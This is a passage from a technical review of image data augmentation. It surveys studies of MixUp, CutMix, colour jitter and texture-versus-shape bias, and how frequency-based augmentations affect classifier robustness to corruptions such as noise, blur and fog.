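MixUp with a large α can cause a network to misclassify a training example, as a case with three points shows. Suppose the "images" are single numbers, with cats at 0 and 2 and a dog at 1, and α is so large that λ is nearly always close to one half. There are nine equally likely ordered pairs. Two of them combine the cat at 0 with the cat at 2, giving blends close to 1 with the label "cat". Only one pair, the dog with itself, gives a point at 1 with the label "dog". The training data around 1 are therefore two thirds cat, and a network with a smooth output will misclassify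 the dog. With α = 1, the blends of the two cats spread over the range from 0 to 2, and the problem largely disappears. Such collisions are probably rare among photographs, since a blend of two cats seldom looks like a dog, but they are a reason to be wary of large α when classes interleave.

CutMix has a comparable weakness. Oh and Yun say their earlier work showed that mixing with masks can lead away from the best possible classifier, although it needs fewer training examples.

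*A Survey on Mixup Augmentations and Beyond* (2024) describes another failure, a U-shaped curve on many datasets in which networks trained with MixUp for very many epochs begin to get worse. The proposed explanation is that a blend's label is partly wrong, because its true class doesn't change in exact proportion to λ, and the network fits the clean features first and the label errors later. This agrees with the finding by Zou and colleagues that the benefit arrives early. It does not contradict the larger gains from longer training that MixUp's inventors saw on ImageNet, since 200 epochs there may still be before the turning point.

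### Distorted images and unfamiliar classes

None of the feature models includes blur, fog or a change of colour. They generate test images the same way as training images, so their theorems concern clean accuracy and don't imply robustness to corruption. Shen and colleagues do claim one kind of robustness: a network that has learned all the features stays accurate when their proportions change, for instance when left-facing cows become common. A distortion, however, damages the feature itself. Real images often contain several features of their class, so a network that has learned more of them may still be able to use one when blur destroys another. In Oh and Yun's model each image has only one such feature, so learning more features doesn't help when that one is destroyed.

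The expansion of the MixUp loss has been easier to test on distorted images because it leads to a practical recommendation. If MixUp in effect trains on shrunken images, then test images should be shrunk too, and the outputs stretched back. Carratino and colleagues tried this on ImageNet with ResNet-50 and α = 0.5. On clean images, accuracy rose slightly, from 77.7% to 77.8%, and calibration error fell from 7.1% to 2.8%. On ImageNet-C, accuracy fell from 47.6% to 47.2% and calibration error rose from 7.9% to 11.0%. On the corrupted CIFAR sets, the disadvantage of rescaling grew with the severity of the distortion. Carratino and colleagues state that their analysis holds only for in-distribution data, and these results are consistent with this limit.

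If small derivatives explain MixUp's benefit under corruption, an explicit penalty on derivatives should add to it. *Improving Mixup Calibration with Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Hu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) combined MixUp with a penalty on the gradient of the loss. With an 18-layer network, MixUp alone raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 75.45% to 79.25%, and adding the penalty raised it to 80.75%. This was the penalty's largest effect on corruption accuracy in six comparisons covering three mixing methods and two datasets. Accuracy fell slightly in two of the six, while calibration error fell in all six, sometimes by more than half. The penalty therefore acted mainly on confidence. It seems likely that accuracy under blur or fog depends largely on something other than the size of derivatives, although MixUp may already have made them small enough that the penalty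 could add little. The paper also proves a bound on the error of networks trained with such a penalty on augmented data, which extends the theory to the combined method.

The models also leave out unfamiliar inputs, but we can work out how Oh and Yun's networks would respond to them. An image containing only unknown features would produce an output near zero, however the network was trained. A plainly trained network also gives an output near zero for familiar images with rare features, so its output would not distinguish them from unfamiliar images. A network trained with CutMix responds fully to every familiar feature, so its output would distinguish familiar images from unfamiliar ones. This advantage assumes that different features have nothing in common. Real unfamiliar animals often share features with familiar ones, and a network that has learned more features then has more that can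 trigger a mistaken response.

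## What inspection of trained networks shows

Researchers inspect networks trained on photographs indirectly because, unlike the theorists' artificial images, photographs have no known list of features to check a network against. They compare the internal responses of two networks, map which parts of a picture affect the answer, or present pictures in which two clues point to different answers. Each method answers a narrow question, and some results depend on how they are measured.

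### How far augmentation changes a representation

Iceland and Kanan (2023), in *Understanding the Benefits of Image Augmentations*, measured how much each of ten augmentations changes what a network learns, compared with training without any. They trained ResNet-32 and ResNet-56, which have fewer than a million weights each, from scratch on CIFAR-10. They also fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, which have about 11 and 23 million weights, on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller set with 200 classes. They trained each design twelve times, twice with no augmentation and once with each of the ten options. They counted flips and crops as augmentations, so their baseline networks trained on unaltered images.

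Their measure was centred kernel alignment (CKA). For one layer of one network, CKA starts from a table of how similar the layer's responses are for every pair of test images. It does the same for the other network and then compares the two tables, K and L:

CKA = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L))

HSIC, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, is roughly a covariance between the entries of the two tables. The result is 1 if both networks group the images the same way and 0 if their groupings are unrelated. It doesn't depend on which filter detects which pattern.

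Two networks trained in the same way from different random starts also differ somewhat. Iceland and Kanan therefore defined the impact of an augmentation as the further drop in similarity:

impact = [CKA(none₁, none₂) − ½·(CKA(none₁, aug) + CKA(none₂, aug))] / CKA(none₁, none₂)

If the two unaugmented networks have a similarity of 0.80 and the augmented network has an average similarity of 0.675 to them, the impact is (0.80 − 0.675) / 0.80, or 15.6%. The table shows the impact for six of the ten options, averaged over the convolutional layers, with test accuracy in brackets.

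| Augmentation | ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-50, Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixUp | 7.26% (88.2%) | 3.28% (80.8%) | 16.91% (49.8%) | −0.14% (77.4%) |
| CutMix | 4.92% (88.4%) | 15.63% (88.5%) | 2.11% (71.3%) | 5.75% (78.0%) |
| Brightness jitter | 6.37% (82.4%) | 5.74% (83.2%) | 1.15% (71.2%) | 1.02% (77.5%) |
| Hue jitter | 0.28% (85.0%) | 3.93% (80.6%) | 2.40% (70.1%) | 1.84% (76.5%) |
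| Cutout | −1.12% (87.8%) | 2.26% (87.8%) | 0.14% (71.7%) | 0.04% (77.6%) |
| Flips and crops | 1.83% (92.0%) | 2.94% (91.0%) | 4.56% (73.2%) | 3.05% (79.2%) |

Iceland and Kanan conclude that augmentations combining two images affect a network considerably more than those altering a single image. The two largest figures, 16.91% for MixUp and 15.63% for CutMix, support this, but the MixUp figure is doubtful. The ResNet-18 trained with MixUp reached only 49.75% accuracy, while the same network reached between 70% and 73% with each of the other nine options. The MixUp network's representation may differ so much only because its training failed.

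The other figures only partly support the conclusion. In each of the four networks, one of the two mixing methods had less impact than a simple colour change. Brightness jitter had more impact than CutMix on ResNet-32 and more than MixUp on ResNet-56, and hue jitter had more than CutMix on ResNet-18 and more than MixUp on ResNet-50. Each condition was run only once, so chance may explain much of the variation. Solarising, which inverts bright pixels, had an impact of −0.01% on ResNet-32 but 7.02% on the similar ResNet-56. A negative impact means the augmented network was closer to the two baselines than they were to each other, which is hard to explain except as noise.

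The pattern across layers seems more dependable. In the two networks that started from ImageNet weights, the changes were mostly in the later layers, probably because the early layers already had general-purpose filters for edges and colours. In the networks trained from random weights, the early layers changed too.

CKA measures the size of a change but not its direction. On ResNet-32, brightness jitter had more than three times the impact of flips and crops, and accuracy was almost ten percentage points lower. Overall, Iceland and Kanan found no strong link between impact and accuracy. In one ResNet-56 layer they examined, CutMix had lowered the similarity by 21% and Cutout by 2%, but for a photograph of a hen, the CutMix network's response maps looked no more different from the baselines' than the Cutout network's did.

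A large impact isn't evidence of robustness either. Iceland and Kanan computed CKA on undistorted pictures, and a network that had lost its response to colour could move as far from the baseline as one that had become more stable under noise. A test of robustness or detection would need distorted or unfamiliar pictures as well.

### Whether MixUp distorts what a network learns

Harris, Marcu and colleagues (2020), in *FMix*, argue that MixUp distorts the function a network learns, while CutMix leaves it largely intact and improves accuracy by making memorisation harder. They reason that a small convolutional filter on a CutMix image usually covers pixels from only one of the two pictures, so it receives natural input except along the edges of the pasted box. On a MixUp image, every filter receives a blend of both pictures.

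Harris and colleagues' main evidence comes from variational autoencoders (VAEs), networks that compress an image into a short code and then rebuild the image from it. They trained VAEs on plain, MixUp and CutMix versions of CIFAR-10 and estimated how much information the codes contained about ordinary test images. The estimate was 78.1 for plain training, 70.4 for MixUp and 83.2 for CutMix, with a spread of less than 1 over five runs. The MixUp network also rebuilt test images less accurately, with an error of 0.288, compared with 0.256 for plain training and 0.254 for CutMix. So MixUp images are worse than CutMix images for learning what ordinary pictures contain.

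The implications for classifiers are less clear. Harris and colleagues say they don't expect the codes to correspond directly to a classifier's features. A VAE also uses no labels, whereas much of CutMix's gain in accuracy comes from mixing them.

Harris and colleagues therefore turned to classifiers, using a heat-map method called Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping). Grad-CAM takes the response maps of a convolutional layer, usually the last one, and weights each map by how strongly the score of a chosen class depends on it. It then sums the weighted maps and enlarges the result to the size of the picture. The brightest areas contributed most to the score.

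Harris and colleagues added up the values in each heat map and averaged the sums over the CIFAR-10 test set, for five separately trained 18-layer networks per method. The averages were 146 for the baseline, 162 for MixUp and 131 for CutMix, with spreads of 3 to 6. These numbers measure the total brightness of the heat maps, not information or distortion. The researchers take the higher MixUp figure as a sign that more features contribute to each decision, which would be expected if MixUp keeps a network from relying on details specific to single pictures.

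The heat maps don't support the other half of the argument, that CutMix leaves the learned function intact. CutMix's figure is 15 below the baseline's and MixUp's is 16 above, so by this measure both methods changed the classifier by about the same amount, in opposite directions.

Harris and colleagues also attacked the classifiers with deliberately altered images. MixUp improved accuracy under uniform noise and under DeepFool, an attack that searches for a small change to the image that alters the classifier's answer. MixUp's advantage disappeared when they counted an image as correct only if the network withstood every attack they tried. They suggest that MixUp protects mainly against changes that resemble its own blends.

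### Heat maps and the location of objects

Yun and colleagues wanted CutMix, like Cutout, to make networks use the whole object. They tested this with weakly supervised localisation, in which a network trained only on class labels has to locate the object. The program computes a heat map, keeps the area above a threshold, draws the smallest box around it and compares that box with one drawn by a person.

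With ResNet-50 on CUB-200-2011, a set of photographs of 200 bird species, localisation accuracy was 49.4% for the baseline, 49.3% with MixUp, 52.8% with Cutout and 54.8% with CutMix. The ranking was the same on ImageNet, but the differences were small: 46.3% for the baseline, 45.8% with MixUp, 46.7% with Cutout and 47.3% with CutMix. Yun and colleagues conclude that MixUp harms localisation because its ambiguous images lead the classifier to rely on even smaller regions. But with VGG, an older design, MixUp raised their localisation accuracy on the bird photographs from 37.1% to 41.7%, which doesn't fit this explanation.

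The usual rule for this task counts a box only if the predicted class is also correct, so better classification raises the localisation score even when the boxes are no better. On ImageNet, CutMix raised classification accuracy by 2.3 percentage points and localisation accuracy by only about 1, so the localisation gain may be weak evidence of better heat maps. The gain on the birds is larger and harder to explain by better classification.

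Yun and colleagues also built object detectors, which find and name every object in a scene, from their ImageNet networks. On the Pascal VOC benchmark, one detector scored 75.6 when it started from the baseline network, 73.9 from the MixUp network, 75.0 from the Cutout network and 76.7 from the CutMix network. With a second detector, CutMix raised the score by 0.9 points and the other two methods barely changed it. This test doesn't rely on heat maps, so it gives better evidence than the boxes did that CutMix produces features useful for locating objects.

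Won, Bae and Kim (2023), in *Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation on Interpretability of Neural Networks*, object to the box test. Once the program has applied the threshold, only the outline of the bright area matters, so a heat map brightest on the dog and one brightest on the grass around it can produce the same box. Won and colleagues instead measured the share of a heat map's total brightness that falls inside the box drawn by a person. They used 2,000 ImageNet pictures, published ResNet-50 weights for each augmentation, and five ways of computing heat maps.

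Averaged over the five, the share was 0.559 for the baseline, 0.500 for CutMix and 0.489 for MixUp. The baseline also had the best average on a second measure, which accounts for how spread out the heat map is. So the network with the lowest classification accuracy had the heat maps that best matched the objects, and CutMix did worse than the baseline on both measures despite its advantage in the box test.

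A large part of the gap comes from one of the five methods, guided backpropagation, where the share was 0.651 for the baseline, 0.485 for CutMix and 0.403 for MixUp. Averaged over the other four methods, the baseline's lead was much smaller, at 0.536 against 0.504 for CutMix and 0.511 for MixUp, which was slightly ahead of CutMix. With Grad-CAM alone, the gap was only 0.02 or 0.03. A low share isn't necessarily a fault in the classifier, since the water around a boat is legitimate evidence that the object is a boat.

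Won and colleagues also examined faithfulness, meaning whether a heat map identifies the pixels that the network relies on. The standard test deletes the brightest pixels and measures how the class score changes. This test favours networks that tolerate missing pixels, and Yun and colleagues had found that CutMix and Cutout greatly reduce errors when a black square hides part of the picture. Using a version of the test they devised to reduce this bias, Won and colleagues found that networks trained on mixed images had less faithful heat maps, and that mixing the labels was an important cause.

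In *An Approach Based on Class Activation Maps*, the most systematic comparison of heat maps, Dorneles, Garcia and Carbonera (2025) trained EfficientNet-B0, a compact convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with seven augmentations: CutMix, colour jitter, histogram equalisation, Gaussian blur, random cropping, elastic distortion and affine transformation (rotating, shifting, scaling and shearing). They trained three networks per augmentation and one baseline, all from the same starting weights. Their version of CutMix kept the main image's label, so the experiment tests the effect of pasted pixels but not of mixed labels.

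For each of the 10,000 test images, they compared the Grad-CAM map of an augmented network with that of the baseline, using seven measures:

- the mean absolute difference and the mean squared difference between the two maps, pixel by pixel
- the Pearson and Spearman correlations between the maps
- the overlap between the brightest 20%, 10% and 5% of pixels in each map

An eighth measure compared the predicted class probabilities. The seven augmentations gave similar results on all eight measures. The median correlation with the baseline map was below 0.5 for each augmentation, and the overlap shrank as the comparison narrowed to the brightest pixels. The predicted probabilities mostly stayed close to the baseline's even where the maps differed.

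To look for finer differences, Dorneles and colleagues checked whether pairs of augmentations changed the maps of the same images. They counted how often each pair was among the four most strongly correlated across the eight measures. CutMix, colour jitter and affine transformation often appeared together, as did blur and elastic distortion. Blur and CutMix were one of the four most weakly correlated pairs on every measure, and equalisation seemed to have a profile of its own. They caution that the underlying differences are small. For the mean absolute difference, the correlations ranged only from 0.58 to 0.67.

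These profiles are therefore tentative, and the study's design raises two further doubts. Unlike Iceland and Kanan, Dorneles and colleagues did not compare the baseline with a second unaugmented network, so the maps might have changed almost as much between training runs without augmentation. Each augmented training set also contained every original image plus an altered copy, so the augmented networks had twice as many training steps as the baseline.

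### Texture, shape and colour

A heat map can show that a cat's face influenced the answer, but not whether the network responded to the outline of the ears, the texture of the fur or its colour. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, separated shape from texture with pictures in which the two conflict, such as a knife with elephant skin. Shape bias is the share of answers that match the shape, among all answers that match either the shape or the texture. People mostly name the shape, but an ordinary ResNet-50 named the shape for 11.7% of the pictures and the texture for 48.4%, a shape bias of 11.7 / 60.1, or 19.5%.

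Convolutional networks can learn to classify by shape. Hermann and colleagues trained networks on images that combined the shape of one class with the texture of another, using the shape as the label, and the networks learned the task without difficulty. The reliance on texture therefore seems to come from ImageNet and from how developers train on it, including the augmentation they use.

Random cropping is one cause of the networks' bias towards texture. The standard ImageNet version keeps a window covering anywhere from 8% to 100% of the picture, which often removes much of an object's outline but leaves its texture. When Hermann and colleagues replaced random crops with central ones, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, while its ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 70.7%. Shape bias also rose in the three other designs they tried.

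They then kept the random crops and added one augmentation at a time, each applied to half of the images:

| Added augmentation | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Rotation by quarter turns | 19.4% | 75.7% |
| Cutout | 21.4% | 76.9% |
| Gaussian blur | 25.2% | 75.8% |
| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| Gaussian noise | 30.7% | 75.6% |

In Hermann and colleagues' experiments, blur and noise shifted the network towards shape, which makes sense because they damage fine texture more than outlines. Colour distortion shifted it about as much as blur did, without reducing accuracy. Cutout had almost no effect, perhaps because it leaves both texture and outline intact outside the part of the object it hides. The experiments did not include MixUp or CutMix.

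The effects added up when the changes were combined. A network trained with colour distortion, blur, noise, larger crops, stronger augmentation settings and three times as many epochs had a shape bias of 62.2% and an ImageNet accuracy of 71.1%. It was trained without Stylized-ImageNet, the set of artificially restyled pictures that earlier researchers had used to increase shape bias.

Greater reliance on shape did not bring a matching gain in accuracy on unusual pictures. Colour distortion alone raised accuracy on hand-drawn sketches of the ImageNet classes from 22.4% to 28.1%. The later additions raised shape bias by another 36 percentage points but accuracy on sketches by only 2.4 points. Sketches contain little texture or colour, so they should favour a network that relies on shape. Because the gain was small even on sketches, a high shape bias is weak evidence of robustness to fog or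 noise, which can also obscure outlines.

Colour jitter could also make a network insensitive to colour, which would be a disadvantage where colour identifies the class. Zini, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2022), in *Planckian Jitter*, found this effect in self-supervised training. This method uses no labels and teaches a network to give two altered copies of a picture the same representation. The default recipe applies colour jitter and turns some pictures grey. If the copies differ in colour, the network has to ignore colour to match them.

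Zini and colleagues computed a colour selectivity index for each neuron in the last layer. They divided the neuron's response to grey versions of its preferred image patches by its response to the coloured originals and subtracted the result from one, so a neuron that responds equally to both scores 0. Networks trained with the default recipe had far fewer colour-selective neurons than networks trained with Planckian jitter, the researchers' alternative, which varies the colour of the light only as natural light varies, from reddish to bluish.

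They then trained a simple classifier using each network's features, first on CIFAR-100 and then on small pictures of 102 kinds of flower.

| Colour changes in self-supervised training | CIFAR-100 | Flowers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9% | 36.5% |
| Default recipe | 59.9% | 30.0% |
| Default recipe without grey pictures | 42.0% | 37.0% |
| Planckian jitter | 47.3% | 42.8% |

The default recipe greatly improved accuracy on CIFAR-100 and reduced it on flowers. Without the grey pictures, accuracy on both was nearly the same as with no colour changes, so colour jitter did little on its own here.

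The loss of accuracy on flowers also depended on resolution. With networks trained on ImageNet and full-sized pictures, the default recipe scored 93.2% on flowers and Planckian jitter scored 90.3%, presumably because shape and texture are enough to identify a flower in a detailed picture. On a collection of textures, the default recipe still scored lower than Planckian jitter, at 71.4% compared with 77.4%.

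Self-supervised training penalises a network when a colour difference between the two copies of an image changes its response. An ordinary classifier only has to predict the label, so it can still use whatever colour information remains useful after the jitter. Yan and Huang (2020), in *Do CNNs Encode Data Augmentations?*, found that ordinary ImageNet networks retain information about colour changes. They made two versions of a picture that differed in a property such as saturation, then trained a simple linear model to identify the more saturated version from a ResNet-18's activations. On new pictures, where guessing gives 50%, the linear model was right 100% of the time for brightness and contrast, 98% for saturation and 72% for hue.

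The early layers contributed most to these predictions, and the signal faded in deeper layers. A network could therefore detect a colour change early and largely discard it before the final layer. For hue, though, a model that used the raw pixels reached 65%, so the network's features added little. Yan and Huang did not compare networks trained with and without colour jitter, so their results don't show how much of the fading is due to augmentation.

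A loss of colour information would make unfamiliar inputs harder to detect when colour distinguishes the unknown class. A network that responds the same way to red and yellow flowers cannot flag a yellow species as unfamiliar if the only similar species in its training set is red. None of these experiments tested that case.

### Gains and losses by class

An augmentation that suppresses one kind of clue should harm the classes that depend on that clue. Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun had reported that cropping and colour jitter help some classes and harm others. Lee, Lee and Kim (2023) looked for such losses with MixUp and CutMix in *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation Are Class Dependent*. They measured recall, the share of a class's pictures that the network classifies correctly, and averaged it over at least five training runs.

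On CIFAR-100 with a 50-layer network, MixUp raised overall accuracy from 78.9% to 80.4%. Recall rose in 76 classes and fell in 24, with the largest gain for beetles (7.3 percentage points) and the largest drop for dolphins (6.7). On ImageNet with ResNet-50, MixUp and CutMix both improved overall accuracy, but recall fell in 332 of the 1,000 classes with MixUp and in 225 with CutMix.

Some of these losses are probably chance. ImageNet has 50 validation pictures per class, and the average loss among the 332 classes was 2.2 points, or about one picture. The losses on CIFAR-100 are less likely to be chance. In a small WideResNet, CutMix lowered recall in 21 classes by an average of 7.4 points. The spread was very wide, so a few classes must have lost far more.

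Lee and colleagues could not predict the affected classes from their subject matter or from their recall without mixing. But when they gave blended pictures to a standard ResNet-50 and increased the share of the second picture, evidence for the original class usually disappeared faster in classes that MixUp harms than in classes that it helps. A dolphin label of 0.7 may therefore overstate how much of the dolphin is still recognisable when its picture has a weight of 0.7 in the blend.

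DropMix is meant to reduce the harm that MixUp and CutMix do to some classes, and it works by leaving a random share of the training pictures unmixed. In the small WideResNet, leaving 40% unmixed reduced the number of classes harmed by MixUp from 32 to 21 and raised overall accuracy from 75.2% to 76.0%. On ImageNet, with 10% unmixed, the number of harmed classes fell only from 332 to 316 for MixUp and from 225 to 187 for CutMix.

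Mixing also lowered the networks' confidence. Across all four networks that Lee and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100, average confidence fell further in the classes that lost recall than in those that gained it. With MixUp in the small WideResNet, it fell by 0.24 in the harmed classes and by 0.20 in the others. A detector based on softmax confidence would be more likely to flag ordinary pictures from the harmed classes as unfamiliar.

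## Why protection against one distortion can cost accuracy under another

Training on noisy images makes a classifier far more accurate under noise, but often less accurate in fog or at low contrast. Ford and colleagues found the same kind of loss with adversarial training, in which each training image carries a small change computed to mislead the network. Under the most severe contrast corruption in CIFAR-10-C, an ordinary network classified 85.66% of images correctly and an adversarially trained one 55.29%. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Lopes and colleagues (2019) explain such losses by proposing that a network that learns to ignore one range of spatial frequencies has to rely more on the others, so distortions there do more damage.

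### Spatial frequency

Spatial frequency describes how quickly brightness changes across an image. A sky that darkens gradually towards the top is a low-frequency pattern, and the hairs in a cat's fur are a high-frequency one. The Fourier transform rewrites any image as a sum of striped waves. Each wave has a frequency, a direction, an amplitude (how strong the stripes are) and a phase (where they fall). In an image 32 pixels wide, the coarsest wave with vertical stripes has one light and one dark band, and the finest alternates from one pixel to the next.

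Most of the energy in a photograph (the sum of the squared amplitudes) is at low frequencies, but networks can classify images from low or high frequencies alone. When Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet networks on heavily filtered images, accuracy was above 30% with only blobs of colour left, and about 50% with only fine detail that people can barely see.

A distortion has frequencies too. If X is the original image and C(X) the distorted one, the difference C(X) − X contains everything the distortion changed. Yin and colleagues pass this difference through a filter H that keeps only high frequencies, and compute

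high-frequency share = ‖H(C(X) − X)‖² / ‖C(X) − X‖²

The score is an average over all test images and severities. Noise spread evenly over all frequencies would score about 0.71 on CIFAR-10, because the filter keeps 27 × 27 of the 32 × 32 frequencies. Blur also tends to score high, since the difference between the original and blurred images is the fine detail that the blur removed. Fog and contrast changes score low. Halving an image's contrast moves every pixel halfway towards the average brightness, so the difference is a faint negative of the photograph, with the same mostly low frequencies.

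### The Fourier heat map

To find out which frequencies a trained network is sensitive to, Yin and colleagues use this procedure:

1. Generate a striped wave U with a single frequency and direction, scaled to length 1.
2. Multiply it by a fixed strength v, and add it to or subtract it from each colour channel of a test image, choosing the sign at random.
3. Repeat this for many test images and record the network's error rate.
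4. Do the same for every other frequency and direction, and plot each error rate as one point on a square map with the lowest frequencies in the centre.

On CIFAR-10, they used 1,000 test images and a wave strength of v = 4, which changes a typical pixel by about 0.125 on a scale from 0 to 1. All the waves are equally strong, so differences across the map come only from the waves' frequency and direction.

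The ordinary CIFAR-10 network made many errors everywhere except at the very centre of the map. Networks trained with Gaussian noise or adversarially were much more robust at high frequencies, but their central area of low error was smaller. Yin and colleagues found the same pattern when they added random noise of fixed total strength. When the noise was restricted to a narrow band of the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made fewer than half as many errors as either of the other two. With high-frequency noise, it made more errors than both.

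### Noise against fog and contrast

The pattern also holds for realistic corruptions. The table gives accuracy, averaged over the five severities, on some of the CIFAR-10-C corruptions for four WideResNet-28-10 networks that were trained differently.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undistorted | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% | 96.9% |
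| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% | 78.3% |
| Frosted-glass blur | 56.8% | 80.5% | 80.2% | 76.2% |
| Motion blur | 80.8% | 77.2% | 80.5% | 84.9% |
| Pixelation | 73.2% | 89.8% | 85.3% | 70.7% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% | 94.6% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| Average of all 15 corruptions | 77.3% | 82.9% | 81.0% | 86.1% |

Noise training raised accuracy under shot noise by almost 25 percentage points and lowered it under contrast changes by about as much. It helped against frosted-glass, Gaussian and zoom blur, but not against motion or defocus blur. Whether it improved robustness overall depends on the measure. Average accuracy rose by more than five points, but the mCE, which Yin and colleagues scale by the ordinary network's errors, fell only from 100 to 98. This scaling gives more weight to changes under distortions where the ordinary network made few errors, such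 as fog, where noise training nearly tripled the error from 10.0% to 28.1%.

The trade-off also appeared on ImageNet with ResNet-50. Noise training raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 44.9% to 69.6% but lowered accuracy in fog from 57.2% to 47.4%. The most direct evidence for the frequency explanation comes from ImageNet networks that Yin and colleagues trained behind a fixed filter. With a filter that removed only the lowest frequencies, accuracy rose to 64.6% in fog and fell to 39.8% under Gaussian noise. The filter adds no noise and no new images, so these changes must come from the frequencies that reach the network. On CIFAR-10, however, a similar filter lowered accuracy under every corruption, with larger drops under high-frequency ones.

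AutoAugment largely avoided the trade-off. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast operations before testing it, because both are among the test corruptions. It still beat ordinary training on 14 of the 15 CIFAR-10-C corruptions (the exception was pixelation) and on 11 of the 12 they tested on ImageNet (the exception was zoom blur). They attribute this to the variety of its operations. But some of the remaining operations also rescale an image's range of brightness, so training on similar images probably contributed to its 95.3% accuracy under contrast changes. Its heat map also showed that the network was less robust than the ordinary one at some frequencies.

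### The fog-noise experiment

Training on low-frequency noise does not always protect against low-frequency distortions such as fog, so frequency cannot be the whole explanation. Yin and colleagues measured how strongly the fog corruption typically affects each frequency, then generated random noise with the same strength at each one, which they call fog noise. A CIFAR-10 network trained on this noise became more robust to low-frequency waves, as its heat map showed, but much less accurate on foggy images.

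| Fog severity | Ordinary training | Training on fog noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.06% | 90.90% |
| 2 | 94.84% | 87.26% |
| 3 | 93.95% | 81.20% |
| 4 | 90.72% | 71.75% |
| 5 | 74.29% | 46.26% |

Yin and colleagues suggest that high and low frequencies are not interchangeable. Photographs carry most of their information at low frequencies, so a network can learn to ignore fine detail with little loss of accuracy, but it can't ignore broad light and shade in the same way. Another likely reason is that a frequency profile leaves out much of what a distortion does. It records the strength of each wave but not how the waves line up, so it misses differences such as the one between simulated fog, a connected haze that also washes out the picture, and fog noise, which is random blotches.

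A later experiment fits this second reason. In *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021) took a network trained with AugMix on 100 ImageNet classes and trained it further on images with altered contrast. Its accuracy improved under fog, frost and changed brightness, and its error on clean images stayed at 11.8%. Contrast changes and fog noise both act mainly on low frequencies, but a contrast change preserves the photograph's layout. The side effects didn't fully match the frequencies involved either, since the contrast training also helped against some kinds of noise but made the network worse under blur.

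Training on other corruptions also did little to improve accuracy in fog. In another test, Yin and colleagues trained networks on every corruption they could implement except the one used for testing. Accuracy under frosted-glass blur rose from 56.8% for the ordinary network to 85.0%, while accuracy in fog rose only from 90.0% to 90.6%.

### Pairing networks with different strengths

One way around the trade-off is to train two networks and average their predictions. Saikia and colleagues trained one for high-frequency distortions, using Gaussian noise and blur, and the other for low-frequency distortions, using contrast changes. They also gave the high-frequency network a penalty on differences between neighbouring values in the maps from its first convolutional layer:

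penalty = Σ |x(i, j+1) − x(i, j)| + |x(i+1, j) − x(i, j)|

Noise makes the values in these maps vary sharply between neighbouring positions, so the penalty favours filters that respond smoothly. Used alone, the penalty reduced errors under noise and blur but increased them on clean images and in fog.

On ImageNet, the specialised pair had a lower mCE (47.9) than a single network trained with AugMix and DeepAugment (53.6) or two such networks averaged together (51.9). DeepAugment distorts images by passing them through damaged image-processing networks. The pair also had a lower clean error than either alternative.

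It is less clear how much of this comes from specialisation. On the 100-class set, Saikia and colleagues also trained a pair in which both networks received noise, blur and contrast changes. Its average error under corruption was 29.0%, against 39.1% for a pair without these augmentations. Dividing the augmentations between the two networks lowered the error only to 28.4%, and adding the smoothness penalty lowered it to 25.9%. Most of the gain therefore came from adding noise, blur and contrast changes, which are all among the test corruptions.

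### Augmentations built from waves and frequency bands

In *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration*, Soklaski, Yee and Tsiligkaridis (2022) added random waves, of the kind used to draw heat maps of a network's weaknesses, to the operations that AugMix combines. Under waves of strength 2, the average error of a CIFAR-10 network fell from 28% to 9%, and its error under the single most harmful wave fell from 83% to 15%. On CIFAR-10-C, the error fell only from 10.9% to 9.9%. On CIFAR-100-C, accuracy at the highest severity improved by more than ten points for several noise and digital corruptions, but fell noticeably for contrast and impulse noise.

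A network can therefore become nearly immune to single waves without gaining much under corruptions that are mathematically sums of such waves. For this reason, Soklaski and colleagues ask how reliable the Fourier perspective is.

The gains are larger when the starting point is weaker. Vaish, Wang and Strisciuglio (2024), in *Fourier-basis functions to bridge augmentation gap*, add a different random wave to each colour channel and train on these images alongside the usual ones. This raised an 18-layer ResNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 73.67% to 88.22%, and its clean accuracy rose slightly. Because the images with added waves have unusual internal statistics, they keep separate normalisation layers for them, each of which rescales the network's responses using averages from only one kind of image. Without this separation, accuracy under corruption was 83.25% and clean accuracy fell by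 almost two points.

They also drew heat maps of ImageNet networks trained with TrivialAugment and found the networks still sensitive to low and middle-to-high frequencies. Adding waves helped mostly in the middle-to-high range. It raised ResNet-50's average accuracy on ImageNet-C from 43.4% to 50.3%.

Yucel, Cinbis and Duygulu (2023) introduced HybridAugment in *HybridAugment++*. The method recombines photographs instead of adding stripes. It blurs one image slightly to extract its low frequencies, adds the high frequencies of another, and keeps the label of the blurred image. An image with the broad shapes of a cat and the fine detail of a dog is labelled "cat", so the network learns that fine detail can mislead. HybridAugment++ also changes the low-frequency part, keeping the phases of the labelled image but replacing the amplitudes with those of a third image. Phases determine where edges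 and shapes lie, so the object usually remains recognisable.

Averaged over five network designs, the reported mCE on CIFAR-10-C fell from 28.3 to 18.3 with HybridAugment on pairs of images and to 14.5 with HybridAugment++. Clean accuracy also fell, from 94.2% to 92.9% and 92.3% respectively. Yucel and colleagues recovered it by adding a version that recombines altered copies of a single image, which also lowered the mCE to 8.9. This full method therefore combines the exchange of frequencies with rotations, colour operations and other ordinary augmentations.

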